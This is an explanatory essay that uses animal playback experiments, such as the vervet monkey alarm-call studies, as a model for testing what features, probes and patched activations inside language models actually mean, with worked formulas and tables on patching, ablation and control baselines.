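# Playback experiments as a model for testing what AI signals mean

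## What a playback experiment is and what corresponds to it in an AI system

A playback experiment presents a recorded or synthetic signal to an animal without the event that normally produces it, and measures the animal's response. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, mostly use sounds. They record a call, play it later through a hidden loudspeaker and film the animals that hear it. *Studying Marine Mammal Cognition in the Wild* (Deecke, 2006) describes playback as probably the most common way to study how wild animals communicate by sound. *The use of playbacks in behavioral experiments* (Rosenthal, 2019) also lists video, vibrational and electrical playbacks, with stimuli that range from untouched recordings to signals constructed mathematically.

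Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of AI systems, have a similar problem. They find a pattern of numbers in a network that appears whenever the text concerns, say, capital cities. They label the pattern, then need to find out whether the label describes what the pattern does. One way is to insert the pattern where its usual cause is missing and see what happens. Ethologists have argued for decades about how to run such tests and what the results show, and much of what they learned applies to interpretability.

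### Separating the call from what surrounds it

When a vervet monkey sees a leopard, it gives a barking call, and other members of its group run up trees. An observer who has watched this happen fifty times can say with some confidence that the call goes with leopards and that the running follows the call. But the observer can't tell what made the listeners run. Each listener may have been responding to the call, to the leopard itself, or to the sight of the caller bolting for a tree. Another fifty sightings would not help much if the three cues kept occurring together.

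A playback experiment separates a call from the events that normally accompany it. Fischer, Noser and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Bioacoustic Field Research*, describe the usual set-up for primates. The researchers wait until, to the best of their knowledge, no predator is around. They check that the animal whose call they will play is out of sight, and they hide the loudspeaker in a direction from which that animal could plausibly be calling. Then they play the call and film a listener, starting the camera early enough to record what the listener was doing beforehand. With no leopard present and no caller in view, a monkey that runs up a tree is responding to the call. If it only looks towards the loudspeaker, the call has drawn its attention, but something else must cause at least part of the running seen in real attacks.

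A sudden noise from a bush might startle any monkey, so the researchers also play control sounds and compare the responses. Fischer and colleagues recommend mock trials too, with all the equipment in place but no sound, so that the animals do not learn to treat the preparations as a cue.

A signal is a call, gesture or other pattern that passes from a sender to a receiver and can affect what the receiver does. The stimulus is what the experimenter presents, and the response is what the experimenter measures afterwards, such as the direction or duration of a look, or a dash for cover. Each stimulus is one exemplar of a class. In a test of leopard alarm calls, for example, the loudspeaker plays one recording of one monkey on one day. Researchers commit pseudoreplication when they play a single exemplar twenty times and count the results as twenty independent cases supporting a claim about the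 whole class. An interpretation is a claim about what a signal stands for or does, so the name "leopard alarm call" already includes an interpretation.

### From describing calls to playing them back

Playback experiments date back to at least 1890, when Richard Garner, an amateur, used an early phonograph to record capuchin and rhesus monkeys in the zoological gardens of Washington and New York and played the calls back to members of the same species. Garner believed that the calls were words and had begun to translate them, according to CARTA's *The Simian Tongue*, a summary of Gregory Radick's history of the subject. Few primatologists followed his lead. *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys* (Ducheminsky, 2013) mentions playbacks to captive and wild primates around 1940, including Carpenter's to gibbons in Thailand, but playback was not yet a main tool for studying what calls mean. Work on other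 animals proceeded separately. In 1964 William Watkins and William Schevill lowered a loudspeaker through the Antarctic ice and played Weddell seals their own sounds.

Most researchers in these years described animal calls by recording them, measuring their structure and noting what was happening at the time. In the 1950s, Peter Marler showed that chaffinches use one call to warn others to flee and another, with a different structure, to gather them to mob a predator. In the 1960s, Thomas Struhsaker distinguished at least 36 sounds in 64 hours of vervet recordings from Kenya, and estimated that they carried at least 21 messages and drew at least 18 different responses. The sounds included separate alarm calls for mammals, birds of prey and snakes.

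This was evidence of context specificity, the degree to which a signal occurs only in one kind of situation. It fit poorly with the prevailing view that animal signals express the sender's emotional or motivational state and do not refer to things in the world. That view went back to Darwin, and the founders of ethology, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, had adopted it. But description alone could not show whether the signals referred to anything. A leopard and an eagle might frighten a monkey in different ways or degrees, and its companions might get everything else they needed by looking around.

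Marler sent two young researchers, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, to Amboseli in Kenya to try playback. After 14 months of fieldwork, they reported in 1980 that the calls alone drew the appropriate escape responses. Their strongest reading of the result was that the calls work somewhat like words. Later work revised that reading, and the claim of word-like meaning was withdrawn, a history Rendall (2021) traces in *Aping Language*. Researchers still use the method and a more modest notion, functional reference. A signal has functional reference if senders give it in a specific context and receivers respond suitably to it even without that context. The definition leaves open what, if anything, goes on in the animals' minds.

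Playback experiments still depend on descriptive research. As Deecke points out, researchers need to know a species' repertoire and social life to form a sensible hypothesis about what a call does, and they need to know what behaviour is normal to recognise a change. A well-designed experiment also needs a good stock of recordings.

### Terms for the inside of a network

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, revises the lists in a sequence of steps (the layers), and finally turns the result into probabilities for the next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how this works in the transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants. Each layer reads the current list, computes something, and adds its result to the list. If $h_0$ is the list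 for the original token, then after layer $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $a_k$ is what layer $k$ adds after gathering information from other tokens (the attention module) and $m_k$ is what it adds after transforming each token's list separately (the multi-layer perceptron). Some rescaling steps drop out of this simplified form. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a shared communication channel. Later layers get the work of earlier ones through this channel, which is why it makes sense to think of its contents as a signal and of the later layers as the receiver.

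An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at some point inside it while processing an input, such as the few thousand numbers for the word "France" after the tenth layer. A feature is a direction or component in the activations to which researchers attach a meaning, such as a direction along which the numbers shift whenever a text mentions a European capital. Individual neurons tend to make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

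Many researchers therefore look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. That is, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and the entries of $z$, nearly all zero, are their weights. For example, it might turn an activation of 2,000 numbers into a list of 16,000 possible features, of which fifty are active. A person or a program then labels each feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Struhsaker studied the vervet calls in a similar way.

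A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner illustrate this with someone throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word they spell from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

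Researchers studying an AI model face a difficulty similar to that of the observer of the vervets. When a prompt mentions France, many activations change together, and the model then writes "Paris". The activation with the convincing label may help cause that answer, or it may be a by-product of something else the prompt set off. To find out which, researchers interfere with the network while it runs, commonly in one of three ways.

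Patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation recorded in another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is". The researcher then repeats the Germany run with one component's activation replaced by the one stored from the France run, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely.

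Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes the operation as $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$, where $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. For example, a researcher might add a direction labeled "formal language" while a model drafts an email, then compare the draft with one written without steering.

Ablation removes or neutralises an activation. For example, a researcher might set one component's output to zero, or to its average value, and check whether the model can still name the capital.

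### What corresponds to what

AI researchers have already borrowed ideas from the study of animals and minds. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour to AI models, including what function a behaviour serves and what mechanism produces it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists patching as a counterpart of optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to activate chosen neurons. Playback is related to these techniques but less invasive, because it changes only what reaches the receiver.

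| Part of the experiment | With monkeys | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of the signal | A leopard near the group | A prompt about France |
| Sender | The monkey that calls | The earlier layers |
| Recording | A tape of the alarm call | An activation stored from an earlier run |
| Means of presentation | A hidden loudspeaker | The patch, which puts the stored activation into a new run |
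| Receiver | The monkeys within earshot | The later layers |
| Response | Escape behaviour, such as running up a tree | The output, such as a higher probability for "Paris" |
| Control | Another sound at similar loudness | A random vector of the same length |

Patching is the closest to playing a recorded call, because the network itself produced the activation on some real input. Steering is more like playing a synthetic call at a volume, $\alpha$, that the experimenter chooses. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the result is an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the network would not reach on ordinary inputs. Ablation, which has no playback equivalent, resembles silencing the caller during a real attack. It tests whether the signal was necessary, while playback tests whether the signal was sufficient.

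Ethologists wait for a quiet moment before playing a call, but a patched run still contains its own prompt, so the word "Germany" still affects the result. This is more like playing a leopard call while an eagle circles overhead. A weak response could then mean either that the activation does little or that the prompt outweighed it.

The random vector in the bottom row corresponds to the control sound. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction may change what a model writes, so a change in the output supports the label only to the extent that it differs from the change a random vector of equal size causes. Barez and colleagues call for a similar comparison with random components of matched size in ablation studies, and they describe missing baselines as a common fault in the field.

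The two fields have also arrived at similar definitions. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Functional reference likewise requires that a call go with a context and that it affect listeners by itself. In practice people use the word "feature" more loosely, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may be non-causal. The looser use is safer while a feature's causal role is still being tested. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three stages in which researchers split a network into components, describe what each component does, and then check whether the description is right. Playback corresponds to the third stage. The analogy is limited, partly because a network's layers are trained together, while the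 caller and listener in a playback experiment are separate animals.

### Three kinds of machine signal

The table describes internal activations, but AI systems produce two other kinds of signal that can be tested the same way. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and several agents may work on the same task and send each other messages. If one agent sends another a message that a software test has failed, the receiver is a complete second model. An experimenter can do the equivalent of playback by delivering that message when no test has failed and watching what the second agent does.

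Models also write out reasoning before they answer. The sender and the receiver are then the same model at different moments, since each new word depends on the text so far. An experimenter can insert a step into the reasoning, or alter one the model wrote, and see whether the answer changes.

Unlike a vervet's bark, messages and written reasoning use words that a human reader already understands, so an interpretation feels obvious before anybody has tested it. But an agent might respond to a message mainly because of its format or apparent sender, and hardly at all because of its content, and a reader couldn't tell this from the text alone.

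## Measuring how specific the signal is before intervening

Suppose researchers play an "eagle alarm" to a vervet and it looks around. The animal is probably looking for an eagle if vervets give this call only when an eagle is near, but it may be looking for a fight if they also give the call during fights. So before playing the call back, researchers need to know all the situations in which it occurs, and roughly how often each situation arises. Interpretability researchers need the same information about a feature before they steer with it.

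### Vervet calls to predators and in fights

Vervet alarm calls were a textbook case of context specificity for decades before anyone systematically analysed their acoustic structure. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) did so in *Vervets revisited*, using the original Kenyan recordings, which Struhsaker made in 1963–64 and Cheney and Seyfarth made between 1977 and 1988. They measured properties of each call, including its duration, number of elements and main frequencies. They then used discriminant function analysis to find the combinations of measurements that best separated the calls by the situation in which the monkeys made them. To test the analysis, they left out one call at a time and checked whether it matched that call to the right situation.

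The analysis classified 98.7% of 235 female calls correctly when it included only calls to predators. But vervets make similar sounds when they fight. When the team added female calls from fights within and between groups, bringing the total to 504, accuracy fell to 71.4%. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) reprints the table of errors. Each row below shows, in percent, how the analysis classified the calls from one situation. The aerial predators were mostly martial eagles, and the terrestrial ones mostly leopards.

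| Actual situation | Calls | Fight between groups | Fight within group | Aerial | Snake | Terrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight between groups | 216 | 55.1 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Fight within group | 53 | 26.4 | 47.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Aerial predator | 38 | 2.6 | 15.8 | 81.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Snake | 33 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 90.9 | 0 |
| Terrestrial predator | 164 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 94.5 |

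The calls to terrestrial predators, known as chirps, stayed distinct, while the calls to eagles and snakes graded into calls from fights. Price and colleagues conclude that chirps are the only female calls that clearly meet the first condition for functional reference, which is that senders give the signal in a specific context.

The drop to 71.4% needs careful interpretation, because 63 of the 144 errors confuse one kind of fight with the other and are not evidence against the alarm calls. The team also picked fight calls that resembled alarm calls and left out screams, so the figure describes accuracy on difficult cases, not on all vervet calls. Still, the difficult cases are the ones that matter for the label "eagle alarm", and the first analysis contained none of them. Fischer warns that comparing two or three contexts may overstate specificity, and calls for systematic tallies of all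 calls in all contexts. The result also depends on how finely researchers divide up the contexts, since hardly any call is specific when the categories are very broad, and almost every call can look specific when they are very narrow.

### How often each situation arises

The table shows that 81.6% of calls to aerial predators sound "aerial" to the classifier. A listener has the opposite problem, because it hears the call and has to work out the situation. That depends on how common the situations are. Suppose that for every eagle encounter there are five fights between groups and five within the group, that each event produces one call of the kind in the table, and that nothing else happens. Then the probability that a call classified as "aerial" comes from an eagle encounter is

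$$P(\text{eagle} \mid \text{"aerial"}) = \frac{0.816}{0.816 + 5 \times 0.171 + 5 \times 0.208} \approx 0.30$$

If the three kinds of event were equally common, the answer would be 68%, even though the sounds are the same in both cases. The five-to-one ratio is only an illustration, but it shows why Fischer wants the tallies to include how often each kind of event occurs.

This calculation measures a classifier using a particular set of acoustic measurements, not the monkeys themselves. Vervets might hear a difference that the measurements miss, although Price and colleagues think this unlikely. The monkeys also have information besides the call. A vervet that sees and hears no fight nearby could reasonably treat an ambiguous call as an eagle alarm, and listeners in the 1980 playbacks consistently looked towards the loudspeaker, as if for more evidence.

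### Labels for features

Feature labels are usually based only on the texts where a feature is most active, which are a small part of the evidence. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers score these labels. In the most common method, a language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the label is scored on how good the predictions are. In an early large study of this kind, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL had labels that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

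Even a convincing label may hold only for the texts it was based on. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events with dates, and in novels, they were about people taking things out of coats and briefcases. Across four collections of text, the neurons they checked showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

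Random directions in BERT's activations looked as meaningful as individual neurons. When shown sets of the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how the activations are laid out. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a theme. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

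Sparse autoencoders were meant to find better units than neurons, but the labels for their features have similar problems and are sometimes too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the label will probably just mention "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on test texts from the same dataset. To expose the mistake, researchers need a hard negative, which is a text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature. Here, any sentence with "Tom" but no "Hello" would work.

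Other labels are too narrow, such as "eagle alarm" for a call that vervets also give in fights. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature labeled "references to coffee" in the model Llama 3.1 that also responds to "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They tested some of the remaining features with counterexamples written by a language model, and none met their strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which also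 requires a feature to respond to paraphrases. The result doesn't rule out that models represent reasoning across many features at once.

A feature can also miss texts that its label covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer. That is only 6%, but the team had already excluded most of the features they sampled, because those features were too rare or did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

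Several features may fit the same label equally well. Ronge and colleagues took five features with labels about coffee from one layer of Llama 3.1 and chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms. This is a small test with hand-picked terms, but somebody choosing a feature to steer with would have only the labels to guide them.

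McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted such overlaps in a public set of 722 features labeled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The count somewhat exaggerates the practical problem, because it pools two models and many layers, and researchers normally know which layer a feature comes from. But the usual scores can't detect the overlap, since a label that fits ten features can score well for each of them. McCann proposes showing a judge pairs of texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If the label doesn't help the judge tell them apart, the judge will be right about half the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related check that tests each label against texts that don't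 activate its feature, including both random texts and texts that activate a similar feature.

High label scores do not even show that the autoencoder has learned much about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding some of their components at or near random starting values. Labels for these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Label scores should therefore be compared with a random baseline.

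Base rates also matter, because label tests often use similar numbers of active and inactive texts, while the property of interest may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive messages and 1% of honest ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of the flagged messages are deceptive. If one message in a thousand is deceptive, that share falls to about 9%. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled as concerning climate change that was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so its activity is almost no evidence that a text concerns the climate.

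### Control tasks for probes

A probe starts with a named property, so it avoids some of the trouble with labels. Its accuracy can still mislead, because a powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as number 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

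$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good without the control. The neural network could memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify.

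*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this design, because it gives each word the same tag in every context. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, and the control removes that dependence.

More recent controls test for shortcuts that a probe is likely to use in a particular experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained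 on test questions, adds a classifier that uses only surface differences between the sets of questions. It also notes that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since the network may store it in another form.

### Why a network need not use what a probe can read

Even if a probe passes all these controls, the later layers may not use the information it reads. This can happen because properties occur together, so a probe might correctly read "European country" in prompts about France while the later layers use only "France". *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes accurately recovered concepts irrelevant to a network's task, and others in which removing a property from the activations often didn't change the network's predictions. For the small models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the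 features behind a probe's score are largely different from those that drive the model's text.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general argument. Let $F(h)$ be the network's output for an activation $h$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction along which none of the observed activations differ from one another. Now imagine a second network with output

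$$\tilde{F}(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is one of the observed activations. The extra term is zero for every observed activation, so the two networks behave identically on all the prompts and any probe or correlation gives the same result for both. But if a researcher steers by adding a vector $u$, the second network's output changes by an extra $\zeta \cdot u$. This can be large or small, positive or negative, unless $u$ stays within the directions already observed. In the experiments, which compared at most eleven prompts at a time, nearly all of the typical steering vector lay outside those directions. A bigger sample would cover more of them, but it would not separate properties that always occur together.

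Guo and colleagues removed single features from three families of models and compared the results with predictions from a linear probe and from the gradient. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change in the activations and is computed by running a calculation backwards through the network. Where removing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe probably scored below 50% because it can predict no change at all, as when it reads only the last token and the feature is active earlier. The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes, so it does not replace the intervention, but it helps researchers choose which features to test. Ethologists have no equivalent and must play the call to find out whether it matters to the listener.

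## The basic test: presenting the signal without its usual cause

The best-known playback experiment is Cheney and Seyfarth's study of vervet monkeys in Amboseli, published with Marler as *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980). The procedure is simple enough to serve as a template for tests on AI systems, but the results are less clear-cut than they appear in most summaries.

### The vervet experiment

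Cheney and Seyfarth followed three groups of about two dozen monkeys each and recorded more than 100 natural alarm calls. Leopard alarms were short tonal calls, usually in a series. Eagle alarms were low, staccato grunts, and snake alarms were high-pitched "chutters". In real encounters, monkeys on the ground ran up trees when they heard a leopard alarm, probably because leopards hunt by ambush and have trouble catching them there. After an eagle alarm they looked up or ran into dense bush, and after a snake alarm they looked at the ground around them.

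For each playback, the researchers hid a loudspeaker near at least five monkeys, including adults of both sexes and young animals. Ducheminsky puts the usual distance at about 15 metres. The researchers filmed the monkeys for ten seconds, played one alarm call, and filmed for ten seconds more. They ran no trial within 15 minutes of a real alarm nearby and did not repeat a recording to the same group within 24 hours. With few exceptions, they used each recording only once. They varied the order of the calls and the position of the loudspeaker.

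Leopard alarms are naturally louder than eagle alarms, which are louder than snake alarms, so a monkey might run up a tree just because the call was loud. The team therefore played some calls at their natural loudness and others at roughly equal loudness. They also made a long version of each type, with five units on average and lasting 3.7 seconds, and a short version with a single unit lasting 0.3 seconds.

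The table shows how many of the 88 trials included each response. The researchers counted a response if at least one monkey spent longer doing it in the ten seconds after the call than in the ten seconds before.

| Position | Alarm | Trials | Ran into a tree, or higher up one | Ran into cover, or out of the tree | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
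| Ground | Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Ground | Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Tree | Leopard | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Tree | Eagle | 17 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Tree | Snake | 9 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

(The text of the paper gives 50 trials on the ground and 38 in trees, which doesn't quite match the table.)

The clearest result is for snake alarms, which made monkeys on the ground look down in 14 of 19 trials. At least one filmed monkey ran up a tree in 8 of 19 trials with leopard alarms and 2 of 14 with eagle alarms, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Monkeys already in a tree looked down about as often as up after an eagle alarm. The three calls changed how likely each response was, but none of them always produced the same response.

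The responses also depended on where the monkeys were. Some monkeys in trees came down when they heard an eagle alarm, but none did when they heard a leopard alarm. Coming down makes sense when the threat is an eagle, which can take a monkey from the outer branches.

### Explanations the experiment excluded

No predator or fleeing caller was in sight. The monkeys' copying each other can't explain the results, because the first monkey to move had nobody to copy, and one monkey's response was enough for a trial to count. A second call can't explain them either, because listeners gave an alarm of their own in only one of the 88 trials.

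The design also tested the older view that alarm calls express only how aroused the caller is. On that view, a long, loud call should have had a different effect from a short, quiet one, and the differences between call types should have shrunk when the calls were equally loud. Neither happened, and the caller's age and sex made no difference to the main pattern. This is good evidence against a simple arousal account, but pitch and rhythm can also make a sound arousing. The three alarms differed in both, and the experiment did not vary them separately. It also left open whether a leopard alarm means something like "leopard" or "climb", or has no meaning of that kind, which remained in dispute for decades.

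Poor sound quality probably doesn't explain the differences. Fischer quotes a recollection that the calls sounded like a monkey in a tin can, but this affected all three types. Bias in scoring the films is harder to assess. An unsigned web page, *Vervet Monkeys*, states that the scorers did not know which call had been played, but the 1980 paper doesn't mention such a precaution.

### Calls that may work as names

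Human listeners could easily tell the vervet alarms apart, but playback is also useful when a difference is so faint that only a classifier detects it. In *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024) analysed 469 rumbles that 101 wild elephants in Kenya had addressed to 117 receivers. A classifier picked the right receiver for 27.5% of the calls, compared with 8% in a control analysis of random data. The control was a more demanding comparison than blind guessing among the 117 receivers, which would succeed less than 1% of the time.

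A classifier that is wrong about nearly three calls in four does not show that elephants hear the difference. *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups*, another study from 2024, found that classifiers predicted an elephant's social group from its rumbles with low accuracy, and concluded that the differences probably do little to help elephants recognise one another. Meerkat calls also differ between groups, but meerkats don't tell the different groups' calls apart.

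Pardo and colleagues played recordings to 17 elephants. Each elephant heard a call originally addressed to it and a call that the same caller had addressed to another elephant. On average, the elephants approached the loudspeaker sooner and called back sooner after the call addressed to them. Both recordings came from the same caller, so familiarity with the caller's voice could not explain the difference.

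Yossi Yovel, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, raised several objections in *Elephants may call each other by name* (2025), a National Geographic article. Yovel considers fewer than 500 calls very few for such a study. Many receivers also had only one caller in the data, and several callers should use the same name. If one elephant habitually said "hi" to a relative and "hey" to a friend, the classifier could learn to tell the two receivers apart even though neither sound was a name.

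The playback result does not depend on the size of the classifier's sample, but it doesn't settle the last objection. An elephant used to hearing "hi" from a particular relative might respond more strongly to that relative's "hi" than to their "hey". Ruling this out would require isolating the supposed name and playing it in another caller's voice. Pardo and colleagues wrote in The Conversation that they did not yet know where in a rumble the names are, or whether different callers use the same name for the same elephant. *Name use by companion parrots*, published in 2026, still describes the evidence for names in wild animals as less than unequivocal.

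### Patching, step by step

Patching is the AI counterpart of a playback experiment, and the earlier France and Germany example shows how researchers run and score it. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain activation represents the country a prompt is about. The test has four steps.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in this property and have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. Here "The capital of France is" is the source and "The capital of Germany is" is the baseline.
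2. Choose a measure of the response. A common one is the difference between two logits, which are the raw scores a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. In this case, it is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin".
3. Run the model on each prompt and record the measure, storing the activation from the source run.
4. Patch the stored activation into a second baseline run, at the same layer and position, and record the measure again.

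The normalised effect then shows how far the patch moved the output from its baseline value towards its source value:

$$E = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{baseline}}{\text{source} - \text{baseline}}$$

For example, suppose the measure is 3.0 in the source run, −1.0 in the baseline run and 2.0 in the patched run. Then

$$E = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

The odds are about 20 to 1 for "Paris" over "Berlin" in the source run, nearly 3 to 1 for "Berlin" in the baseline run, and about 7 to 1 for "Paris" in the patched run. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it reproduced the source result. The effect can also be below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way, or above 1 if it overshoots.

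The size of the effect depends on the measure. If the researcher used the probability of "Paris" in a choice between the two cities, the same three runs would give 0.27, 0.95 and 0.88, and the effect would be about 0.9. The ratio is also unreliable when the source and baseline results are close together. If they differ by only 0.2, an accidental change of 0.3 appears as an effect of 1.5. Researchers therefore need pairs of prompts that produce clearly different outputs, and should report the three original values along with the ratio.

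Two checks can catch mistakes in the procedure. Replacing an activation with a copy of itself should have no effect, just as a trial with a silent loudspeaker should not make monkeys climb trees. Replacing the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position, with the one from the source run should give an effect of exactly 1, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the source run. If either check fails, the code probably has a bug.

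Where the researcher patches also matters. Patching at the word "France" in an early layer transfers nearly everything that distinguishes the two prompts, so a large effect is unsurprising. The researcher would learn more about how the model gets from the country to the capital if patching one component in a middle layer, at the last word of the prompt, had a large effect.

### Sufficiency and necessity

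Inserting the France activation tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer "Paris" with the rest of the Germany run in place. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher starts from the France run and removes the activation, either by ablation or by replacing it with the one from the Germany run. The loss, as a share of the original difference, is

$$L = \frac{\text{source} - \text{result after removal}}{\text{source} - \text{baseline}}$$

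The vervet playbacks tested only whether hearing a call is sufficient to make a vervet respond. The 1980 paper describes the acoustic structure of the calls as both necessary and sufficient, but only as an explanation of why the monkeys responded differently to different recordings. The paper doesn't claim that a vervet must hear a call before it will run from a leopard, and a vervet that sees the leopard presumably runs anyway.

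The two tests can disagree. Suppose two components, A and B, both carry information about the country. The later layers might use them in either of two ways.

| What the later layers require | Effect of inserting A alone | Loss from removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 1 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, A and B are redundant. A researcher who only removed components, one at a time, would find that removing either makes no difference and might wrongly conclude that neither matters. In the bottom row, a researcher who only inserted components would make the same mistake. The top row also shows why normalised effects are not shares of responsibility, since inserting A and inserting B each give an effect of 1, for a total of 2.

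One remedy is to insert and remove components in combinations as well as singly. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 components have more than a million combinations. Researchers usually have to choose which groups to test, for example by looking for components with similar activations.

Removing a component can also mislead because other parts of the network may compensate by changing what they do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified several attention heads, parallel parts of an attention module, that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed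 little before took over.

Something similar could happen among vervets. If a caller fell silent during an attack, another monkey might call, or the listeners might notice the leopard themselves. Compensation can also affect insertion, if later layers counteract the inserted signal. A small effect in either test is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Large effects still need to be compared with those of control stimuli.

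### Control stimuli in the field

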